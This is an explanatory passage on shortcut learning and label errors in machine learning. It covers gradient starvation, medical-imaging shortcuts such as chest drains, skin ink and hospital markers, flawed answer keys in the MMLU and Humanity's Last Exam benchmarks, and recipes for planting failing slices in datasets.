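*Gradient Starvation* gives this effect its name and a formal definition. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

dz*ⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where z*ⱼ is the response to feature j at the end of training and sᵢ is the strength of feature i. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are weakly coupled during training. The proof covers very wide networks, whose behaviour is close to linear in their internal numbers.

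The key experiment used points on a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The experimenters then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position, which left the boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

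The easy feature in that experiment predicted the label perfectly, so starvation should have been at its most severe. Most real attributes are imperfect, and the cases that conflict with them continue to provide a training signal. In the 90% example, the ten conflicting photographs supply half of the remaining signal. But a network can fit those photographs by memorising them instead of learning what a bird looks like, as apparently happened with the 95% feature in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

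If overconfidence in the easy feature keeps a network from learning the others, then limiting confidence should help. *Gradient Starvation* tested this with a penalty on large outputs. On Coloured MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, scoring 9.4% on blank coloured images, the same as the ordinary network. But it also learned shape, which now usually determined its prediction when the two conflicted. The experimenters chose the size of the penalty with access to the test conditions, which a team facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

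The same penalty worked on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the training photographs (0.85%) showed blond men. An ordinary network scored 94.6% on average and 40.4% on its worst group, the blond men. With a version of the penalty tuned separately for each hair colour, the network scored 91.6% and 83.2%. Blond hair is no harder to see on a man, so most of the original failure came from how the network learned, not from a lack of evidence in the photographs. Scarcity probably contributed too, since blond men were a very small group as well as a conflicting one.

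### Chest drains

The best-known cases outside the laboratory come from medical studies published between 2018 and 2020. These studies examined specialised image classifiers, so their figures don't measure how much current vision-language models rely on similar cues.

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an existing pneumothorax detection model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the positive cases had one.

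The study reports AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The difference matters because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

These figures appear to split only the positive cases. They therefore measure only one of the groups in which drain and diagnosis conflict, patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, where reliance on drains causes misses. They do not measure false alarms in patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, such as someone whose lung has already re-expanded. Those false alarms would have helped distinguish reliance on drains from difficulty seeing small, untreated pneumothoraces, which would also cause misses but would not lead a model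 to raise false alarms on drains.

The AUCs are also slightly inconsistent. If both subgroups were compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the subgroup AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The published overall AUC of 0.87 probably comes from a somewhat different set of images or labels.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report a second gap, in the share of the model's positive calls that were correct, which was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because cases without a drain were only a quarter as numerous as those with one. If both figures count the same false alarms, a model that caught the same share of both groups and scored 0.90 with drains would still score only 0.69 without them.

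A simple clustering of the positive images supports the link between drains and errors. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error one. But this also compares different patients, so to show that the drain itself drives the prediction, a researcher has to change the drain while keeping the patient the same.

### Ink on the skin

Researchers could make that change directly for skin cancer. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They ran the photographs through a commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

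| Photographs | Melanomas caught | False alarms on benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 17 of 107 (15.9%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 58 of 107 (54.2%) | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the mole | 23 of 23 (100%) | 3 of 107 (2.8%) | 0.993 |

Since the moles were the same, ink is the obvious explanation for the 41 extra false alarms. The network failed on benign moles with ink markings, where the attribute is present and the target is absent. The chest-drain figures leave out this combination. In their survey, Eyuboglu and colleagues write that the failure was on lesions without markings, but the network missed only one unmarked melanoma.

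AUC fell by less than five points while the false-alarm rate more than tripled. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas. An AUC computed only on images with the attribute therefore does not reflect much of the harm. The harm is evident when a clinic uses a fixed cut-off or has marked and unmarked moles in the same queue.

The cropped photographs isolate the effect of the ink less well. The network did better on them than on uncropped photographs without ink, so cropping must have removed other distractions too. Winkler and colleagues suggest, as a likely cause, that ink was more common on melanomas in the training data, but they did not establish this.

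### Hospitals as a clue to pneumonia

For pneumonia, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) were able to vary the correlation itself. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were positive, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. Part of this difference came from the labelling, because Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

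A model trained on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because the model could also raise it by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both institutions. Metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the body were an especially strong clue, but they were not necessary, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. Using a single hospital would not have solved the problem either, because within Mount Sinai a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common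 on the wards.

Zech and colleagues then built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two institutions. They tested the resulting models on new patients from the same institutions and on patients from a third source, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
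|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models scored on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that the correlation caused the reliance, because the patient sets were built to differ only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The evidence that the models became worse in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide and overlap. A shortcut can also inflate a model's score on data from its own hospitals without making it worse than the alternatives elsewhere. In the original data, the model trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than the models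 trained on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, although the same uncertainty applies.

The experiment also shows a limit of the C ≠ Y definition. In the most lopsided set, 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients came from one institution, yet the correlation between institution and diagnosis was only about 0.22 because most patients there were healthy. Those healthy patients all count as conflicting cases, so the slice contains 45% of the data. For a rare disease, it makes more sense to examine the two conflicting cells separately.

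### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early models for detecting COVID-19 had a more extreme version of the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced a common way of building them, using 408 positive X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, and this is when gradient starvation most weakens the training signal for learning the disease.

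The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Using simpler networks did not close the gap. Neither did counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of the disease on their X-rays, so it is unlikely that the models failed merely because the Spanish cases were subtler.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between one COVID-19-positive image and one negative image. The model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Because the test used only one pair of images, it shows that a marker could affect the model's prediction, but not how often a marker determined it.

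Testing at another hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. Shoulder position also influenced the models, and it differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data in the same way as in the original data. Some of the models' remaining performance on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

The extent of the problem depended on how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one cue, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive images from negative ones, the cue is available as a shortcut. The study found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive Spanish images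 for DeGrave and colleagues, who found that models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on data from elsewhere. The two results are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a separate collection, and because a collection can be free of differences in sharpness and contrast but still contain other differences.

A year after the pandemic began, a systematic review still found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

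### Hip fractures with the circumstances balanced

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, asked how much of a model's performance would remain if the circumstances of the X-ray were unrelated to fracture. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 572 of which showed a fracture, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Hospital data such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89.

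To remove these clues, Badgeley and colleagues paired each X-ray of a fracture in the test set with an X-ray of a similar patient who had no fracture. They matched the patients on more and more variables without changing the model.

| How they chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
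| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching by age and sex, the most obvious precaution, had revealed almost nothing.

The same procedure gave a very different result for the model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, the one that was weaker on cervical fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match in the Adelaide data, so they could have missed some reliance on circumstances. But if the model had depended on them as heavily as the New York one did, its AUC would probably have fallen at least slightly.

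The Adelaide model was better equipped to detect fractures than the New York model. It had about twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The New York model received the whole X-ray at 299 by 299 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues then reduced each image to ten numbers that captured its main sources of variation, the largest of which was the scanner. These numbers were unlikely to preserve a thin crack in a bone. The New York model therefore had little information about fractures but a lot about the scanner, which corresponds to the sky in the bird example.

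## Mislabelled subgroups: errors learned from labels and errors created by scoring

In rare slices and correlation slices, the model gives a wrong answer to a correctly labelled case. In a noisy-label slice, the label itself may be wrong, which can lower the score in two ways. Wrong labels in the training set can teach the model a wrong answer. Wrong labels in the test set can make a correct answer count as an error, even when the model handles the slice as well as any other. The two problems are easy to confuse because both produce a low score on the same group of cases. If the model has learned from wrong labels, it needs to be improved, but if only the test labels are wrong, correcting the test is enough.

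### Why label errors cluster

If labelling mistakes fell at random, every slice would have about the same label-error rate, η. Eyuboglu and colleagues give three reasons why some slices have a higher one. A category may be ambiguous, so that annotators labelling sandwiches disagree about hot dogs. An automatic labelling rule may fail on one kind of input, as when a rule for medical images works for only one type of scanner. Annotators may also lack the knowledge some cases require, as when people from one country label street signs in another.

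These causes affect the model differently. Disagreement about hot dogs gives similar pictures different labels, so the model gets a mixed signal. But if a team labels its bird photographs by searching the captions for the word "bird", every photograph captioned "heron at dawn" gets the label "no bird", and the model gets a consistently wrong signal.

Labels can also come from records written for another purpose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. A label based on such a report may omit findings that are visible in the image because the radiologist didn't think they were worth mentioning.

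### How a wrong test label changes the score

Take a task with two classes, a model whose true accuracy on a slice is a, and test labels that are wrong at a rate η. Assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. A prediction counts as correct whenever it matches the label. Both are right with probability a(1 − η). Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)η, and they then match, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. So

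observed accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

With a = 0.95 and η = 0.30, the measured accuracy is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68. The slice appears 27 percentage points worse than a correctly labelled one, although the model is no worse on it.

Much lower label error rates can make a model appear to fail. The drop from true to observed accuracy is η(2a − 1), or 0.9η for this model. If the labels elsewhere are correct, a slice with slightly more than 11% wrong labels meets the 10-point threshold for degraded performance. Wrong labels also make good and mediocre models look more alike. At η = 0.30, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 64%, only four points below the model with a true accuracy of 95%.

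A team that has estimated η by checking a sample of labels can work backwards:

a = (observed accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η).

At η = 0.30, dividing by 1 − 2η turns a one-point error in the observed accuracy into a 2.5-point error in a. At η = 0.50, every model scores 50%, so the method cannot recover a. With more than two classes, a wrong prediction rarely matches a wrong label, so observed accuracy is closer to a(1 − η).

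The more accurate the model, the larger the share of its counted errors that are really label errors. If 1% of labels are wrong, they account for about 16% of the counted errors of a model with 95% true accuracy, and half of those of a model with 99%. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues describe a car detector that made 155 apparent errors on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Several of these errors were on photographs of cars that ImageNet labels as something else.

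### When the model learns the same mistake

The formula needs another term if the model tends to be wrong on the same cases as the labels:

observed accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η + 2c.

Here c is the covariance between the two kinds of mistake, which is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to coincide. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and a model reproduces all of those mistakes and makes no others. Its true accuracy is 70%, c is 0.30 − 0.30² = 0.21, and its observed accuracy is 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.42 = 100%. That is 32 points higher than the observed accuracy of the model that is right 95% of the time.

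This is a realistic danger because teams often label one collection and then split it into training and test sets, so both contain the annotators' consistent errors. Suppose the annotators mark 95% of distant birds as "no bird", and a model gives the answer it has learned for distant birds 95% of the time. Its accuracy on photographs of distant birds would be as follows.

| Training labels | Test labels | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
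|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Correct | 95% wrong | 95% | 9.5% |
| 95% wrong | Correct | 5% | 5% |
| 95% wrong | 95% wrong | 5% | 90.5% |

In the bottom row, the model misses 19 out of 20 distant birds, yet its observed accuracy is 90.5%, close to the 95% it might score elsewhere. A slice discovery method that compares predictions with these labels would find little evidence of a problem. If the team corrected the training labels but not the test labels, observed accuracy would fall to 9.5%, and the correction would appear to have made the model much worse.

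### Random flips and one-way mistakes

Training on wrong labels doesn't always teach a wrong answer. Let q be the probability that a photograph with a certain appearance contains a bird, and suppose annotators flip labels at random, in both directions, at a rate η. The probability that the photograph carries the label "bird" is then

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = ½ + (q − ½)(1 − 2η).

As long as η is below ½, this is above ½ exactly when q is. The best decision for every photograph is therefore the same as with perfect labels, even if the flip rate is 30% in one slice and 1% in another. With unlimited data, the flips would not harm training.

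Real training sets are limited, so it matters that random flips weaken the signal by a factor of 1 − 2η. At a flip rate of 30%, a model that gives each group of look-alike photographs its most common training label would mislabel a group of 25 about 2% of the time, a group of five 16% of the time, and a single photograph 30% of the time. Where each photograph offers only weak evidence, a team needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many photographs to learn as well as with clean labels, or about six times as many at 30%. Random flips therefore do most harm in small slices. Deep networks add to the problem because they can memorise individual flipped labels, as experiments by Becker and colleagues suggested.

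Many labelling mistakes go mainly in one direction. Annotators overlook a distant bird far more often than they imagine one in an empty sky. If they miss a share r of the birds and never invent any, the probability of the label "bird" is q(1 − r), which is above ½ only if

q > 1 / [2(1 − r)].

With r = 0.40, q has to exceed 0.83. An obvious bird, with q close to 1, is still classified as a bird. A blurred shape that is a bird 70% of the time is classified as "no bird", however much data the team collects. One-way mistakes can therefore change the ideal decision even when the error rate is well below 50%, and they do so for the cases that are hardest to see.

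### Worn joints labelled as normal

The best-known medical example is MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays with each case labelled normal or abnormal. A radiologist re-examined cases and sorted the abnormal ones into subclasses, which made it possible to measure label sensitivity, the share of a subclass originally labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then trained a network on the original labels of 13,942 cases and tested it on 714 others.

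Degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age, was the most common subclass, at 43% of abnormal cases. Its label sensitivity was only 0.60, compared with 0.92 for fractures, and the model's AUC on it was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Metal hardware such as screws and plates appeared in only 11% of abnormal cases, but the model's AUC for hardware was 0.98.

Rarity can't explain this pattern, since the model did worst on the most common subclass. Poor labels are a more plausible cause, but degenerative disease also has subtle features, while hardware is about the easiest thing to see on an X-ray. The two causes may reinforce each other. The labels were also wrong for 15% of the hardware cases, apparently with little effect, as would be expected when the errors run in one direction and the feature is obvious. Separating the effect of label quality from that of subtlety would require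 training the same network on corrected labels and measuring how far the score of 0.76 rises, which this experiment did not do.

The 2019 paper also doesn't specify whether the AUCs use the original test labels or the radiologist's. With the original labels, some X-rays of worn joints would count as "normal", and ranking them as suspicious would lower the model's AUC. But scoring alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.91 to 0.76, because more than a third of the "normal" X-rays would have to show unrecorded degenerative disease that the model couldn't distinguish from the recorded kind.

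These labels may not be wrong. The original radiologists may have seen the worn joints and called the X-rays normal for the patient's age, in which case they and the later reviewer were using different definitions of "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the gap unlikely to matter clinically, since degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

The slice was also hard to find automatically. Simple clustering had separated collapsed lungs with chest drains from those without, but it barely separated out degenerative disease, which made up 12% of the cluster with the most errors and 8% of the one with the fewest.

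### Labels written by rules

Fries and colleagues labelled their heart scans by weak supervision, which combines the outputs of several hand-written rules into a label for each scan. This reduces the hand labelling needed for large training sets, but a rule tends to fail on the same kind of case every time. The heart-scan rules used simple measurements such as area, perimeter and brightness. One rule labelled only 9.8% of the images, while another labelled 90.4% and was right on about two thirds of the malformed valves and half of the normal ones.

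Fries and colleagues reviewed 100 scans that the model trained on the combined votes had classified as malformed valves. Of these, 28 showed a malformed valve, 47 showed a different valve disease, and 25 showed only disturbed blood flow or a flaw in the image. The mistakes followed a pattern, because several of these conditions make the blood flow look irregular, as a malformed valve does.

Rules based on shape and brightness could easily confuse such cases, and a model trained on their votes would learn the same mistakes. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the review covered the model's predictions and not the training labels. Fries and colleagues note that many of these cases are hard even for clinicians who see only the single view the model received. As with the worn joints, difficult images and bad labels would lead to the same errors.

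Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, measured the rules' accuracy directly, using census data with known answers. One rule was 90–100% accurate for one group of people and only 60–70% accurate for the other. The researchers explain such gaps by assuming that each rule suits one kind of case best and becomes less accurate as cases differ more from that kind. A bank's credit-score threshold, for example, might work well for people born in the country but badly for recent immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history. Standard methods for combining votes don't account for these differences, because they assign each rule one accuracy for all inputs.

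Using this model, Shin and colleagues proved that as one group's data move further from the cases a rule suits, the rule's accuracy on that group approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing, while its accuracy on the other group stays the same. This can happen even when the true labels would support a perfectly fair classifier.

In their experiments, the harm varied between datasets. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, a classifier trained on true labels detected positive cases at rates that differed by 12 percentage points between two groups. Training on labels from rules widened the gap to 45 points. On the census data, the gap was about 33 points with either kind of label. To reduce the harm, Shin and colleagues took each case in a group for which a rule worked badly and gave it the rule's vote on the most similar case in the other group. On the bank data, this narrowed the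 gap to 6 points and raised accuracy from 67% to 88%.

Programs that extract labels from radiologists' written reports face the same risk, because reporting habits differ. The rule for labelling pneumonia, for example, varied by hospital and was looser at Mount Sinai. If doctors describe the same finding differently in, say, older and younger patients, an automatic labeller's error rate will also vary by age. The labeller's overall accuracy can't rule this out.

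### Wrong answer keys in language-model tests

Developers usually test language models on questions written by other people, so an error in the answer key mainly affects scoring. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. The experts looked for wrong answers in the key, unclear questions, and questions with no correct option or more than one.

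| Subject | Flawed in any way | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57% | 33% |
| Logical fallacies | 26% | 3% |
| College chemistry | 25% | 21% |
| Professional law | 18% | 2% |
| Formal logic | 13% | 1% |
| Abstract algebra | 9% | 6% |
| College physics | 0% | 0% |
| All 57 subjects (estimate) | 6.5% | 1.4% |

Virology and college chemistry contain about half of the wrong answer keys in the sample, while nine subjects had no flaws. A wrong-key rate of 1.4% would barely change an overall score, but in virology a model that knew every answer would be marked wrong on a third of the questions.

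Gema and colleagues traced many of the errors to the way the questions were copied from their sources. Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys are easy, such as how to describe a pandemic, which suggests a fault in processing the textbook they came from. In chemistry, a rule used in copying often failed on questions that ran over several lines, dropping the last option and turning part of the question into the first.

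The leading models of 2024 scored about 60% on all the virology questions but about 90% on those without flaws, so the original scores made them look weak in the subject. The changes in ranking are less reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first, but only 43 virology questions had no flaws, and the difference between first and fifth place was a single question. GPT-4's published score in human sexuality falls from 91% to 43%, which removing flawed questions can't explain. Of the 100 questions, 83 were sound, and a model that missed only 9% of the full set couldn't have missed more than half of those.

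Gema and colleagues noticed that in professional law and formal logic, models did as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, or better. They suggest that the models may have memorised the test, wrong answers included, during training. The same mistakes would then be in both the training and test data. But the pattern is weak evidence of memorisation, because most of the flawed questions in these two subjects have more than one correct option, and a model can match the answer key by choosing one of them.

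The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, created a different problem. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and a wrong answer key helps a question pass this filter. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 70% of the other 950. Those 665 questions are removed, leaving 285. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions stay in, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 15%. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers didn't require them to check the reasoning fully if that would take more than five minutes.

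FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that about 29% had answers that conflict with the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas.

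The organisers then ran their own check. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. They add that the figure would be 25% if one reviewer's objection were enough to flag a question, which is closer to how FutureHouse worked. Much of the gap between 29% and 18% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. Neither figure is strictly an error rate, since experts can disagree about a correct answer.

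Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the fullest correction so far in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so fewer than 1,143 could affect scores. Models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions were affected. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text questions where the question or answer had changed, and 10 points on all text questions. If the whole gain came from the corrections, they affected 10/38, or about 26%, of the text questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published figures, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

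Some of the gain may come from the method itself. Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers to find suspicious questions and as supporting evidence when revising them. Human experts made the final decisions, but selecting questions where models disagree with the answer key tends to pick out those on which the models originally scored low. If the procedure also biased any corrections towards the models' answers, the new scores would be too high.

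These reviews leave it unclear whether the exam's errors cluster by subject, as those in MMLU do. The 29% figure drew attention to chemistry and biology, but FutureHouse reviewed only those subjects. Phan and colleagues found expert disagreement of 15.4% across the whole exam, not far below the 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Of the questions not confirmed at the first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged the answer wrong in 38% of those in biology and medicine and 37% of those in mathematics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions that need multi-step reasoning, which found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer.

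## How to plant each kind of failure, and what planted failures have shown

Most of the failures described so far have more than one possible cause. The X-rays of worn joints had poor labels, but worn joints are also hard to see. Cervical hip fractures were uncommon, and many of them may also have been subtle. Researchers can know the cause in advance if they build a flaw into the data and then train a model on it. They can test whether the flaw is enough to make the model fail, and whether someone who doesn't know about the flaw could find the failing group. A group made this way is called a planted slice. Its slice strength, α, measures the flaw as a proportion, a correlation or a rate of label noise.

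### The three recipes

Eyuboglu and colleagues start from collections with more labels than the task needs. ImageNet arranges its photographs in a hierarchy of categories, and CelebA has over 200,000 celebrity portraits, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears lipstick. They pick one label as the target and another to define the slice, build a dataset with the flaw, and give the model only the target label.

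| Slice type | What the experimenter does | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Keeps a subclass at a proportion α of its class | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Correlation | Selects cases until the target and an attribute have a correlation of α | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Noisy-label | Flips each label in a subclass with probability α | 0.01 to 0.3 |

dcbench, a public benchmark that includes many of these datasets, has a rare slice of hay within the class "food", since ImageNet's hierarchy counts animal feed as food. Its α is 0.0171, so a class of 10,000 food photographs would include 171 of hay. A class of 1,000 would include only 17. The recipe therefore fixes the subclass's share of the data but not the number of examples available to learn from.

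The test data come from the same mix, so hay is rare there too. Of 2,000 food photographs in a test set, about 34 would show hay. If the model's true accuracy on hay is 60%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 16 points in either direction. With a threshold of 10 points, whether such a slice counts as a failure depends partly on chance.

The correlation recipe takes more arithmetic. Suppose the experimenter wants n photographs, a share μ of them with a bird and a share ν with sky. The number that should have both is

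α × (n − 1) × √(μ(1 − μ)) × √(ν(1 − ν)) + n × μ × ν.

The last term is the number expected if birds and sky were unrelated, and the rest is the surplus that creates the correlation. The two square roots are the standard deviations of the two labels. For 10,000 photographs with μ = ν = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the surplus is 0.6 × 9,999 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1,500, and the last term is 2,500. About 4,000 photographs therefore have both birds and sky, and subtracting from the totals gives the other three cells.

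| | Sky | No sky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird** | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| **No bird** | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Sky matches the label in 80% of the photographs and conflicts with it in 20%, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Re-sampling with correlation* (Audinet, 2025) derives a simple formula for this evenly split case. At correlation α, each aligned cell gets (1 + α)/4 of the data and each conflicting cell gets (1 − α)/4. The conflicting cases therefore make up 40% of the data at α = 0.2 and 10% at α = 0.8.

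The appendix by Eyuboglu and colleagues mistakenly gives the standard deviation as μ(1 − μ), which is the variance, because it omits the square root. With the printed formula, the surplus in the example shrinks from 1,500 to 375, the cells become 2,875, 2,125, 2,125 and 2,875, and the correlation is 0.15 instead of 0.6. In general, the printed formula gives at most a quarter of the intended correlation, so the planned range of 0.2 to 0.8 would become 0.05 to 0.2 at best.

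The error may exist only in the write-up. Counting the cases in each cell of the released datasets would show whether it does. At α = 0.6 with even splits, 20% of the cases should conflict under the correct formula and 42.5% under the printed one.

How common each feature is limits how strongly the two can be correlated. If 5,000 of 10,000 photographs show birds and 1,000 show sky, a correlation of 0.6 would need 1,400 photographs with both, more than the number that show sky. Even if every photograph with sky also had a bird, the correlation would be only 0.33. The original collection also has to contain some examples of every combination. Audinet draws photographs with replacement, so a rare combination can supply as many as the recipe needs, but some photographs then appear more than once. An experimenter who does this should split the collection into training and test sets first, or copies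 of the same photograph may end up in both.

### Trained and simulated models

Testing also requires a model that fails on the flawed dataset, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used two kinds. They produced the trained models by taking a standard network with random initial settings and training it on each planted dataset, with ten passes through the data for images. They counted a dataset as a valid test only if the model's accuracy on the planted slice was more than 10 points below its accuracy elsewhere.

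Trained models fail for real reasons, but they may also fail in ways nobody planned. A network trained on the food photographs might do badly on soup as well as hay. A slice discovery method that identified the soup photographs would be right about the model but would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.

The simulated models avoid this problem because they involve no network. For each example, the researchers draw a random prediction with odds that depend only on the label and whether the example is in the slice. They set accuracy at 40% inside the slice, and outside it at 75% for photographs and 80% for medical data. Errors outside the slice are random, so a second coherent failure is unlikely.

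Simulated models give researchers this control but leave out the cause of the failure. A simulated model of the hay dataset does badly on hay because the researchers set its accuracy there to 40%, and it would do just as badly if hay were common. Researchers can use simulated models to measure how hard it is to find a group of a given size and appearance, but not to test whether scarcity, a shortcut or bad labels leave different traces in a model, since none of the three affected the predictions. The gap of 35 or 40 points is also larger than many real ones, and Eyuboglu and colleagues expect trained models to have smaller gaps.

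### When the planted errors reach the test labels

Anyone planting wrong labels must choose whether to put them in the training set alone or in the test set too. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, and describe the noise as a property of the whole dataset. Taken at face value, this means the test labels contain planted errors at the same rate as the training labels. The file list in dcbench's *Tasks* is consistent with this, because each problem includes the model's predictions with their targets but no separate set of clean labels.

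By the formula for observed accuracy, a model that is right on 95% of cases everywhere would then appear to fail on any slice with an α above about 0.11, only because wrong test labels lower its score. At α = 0.01, they lower the score by less than a point, so such a slice can count as a failure only if the model really is worse on it.

The noise may do little harm in training. Hay lies wholly within the class "food", so the noise only changes labels from "food" to "not food". At α = 0.3, this changes the best answer only for photographs with less than a 71% chance of showing food, and a clear photograph of hay is well above that. A network can still memorise some of the wrong labels or become less certain. But in the settings with the most noise, much of the measured failure probably comes from the test labels. A method that finds these slices has then shown that it can find mislabelled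 test cases, which is useful, but not that it can find a mistake the model has learned.

A researcher can check the released files directly for planted errors. Every member of the hay slice is food by construction, so any member with the target "not food" has a planted error. If the test targets contain such errors, the researcher can correct them and measure how much of the gap remains.

A few released settings may be noisier than the paper describes. dcbench's documentation shows an α of 0.4 for the target "vehicle". This is presumably a noisy-label slice, since the public correlation slices all come from the portraits, and 0.4 is above the stated maximum of 0.3. If the test labels are also this noisy, a model that is right 95% of the time would score only 59% on the slice.

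### Experiments that keep the test set clean

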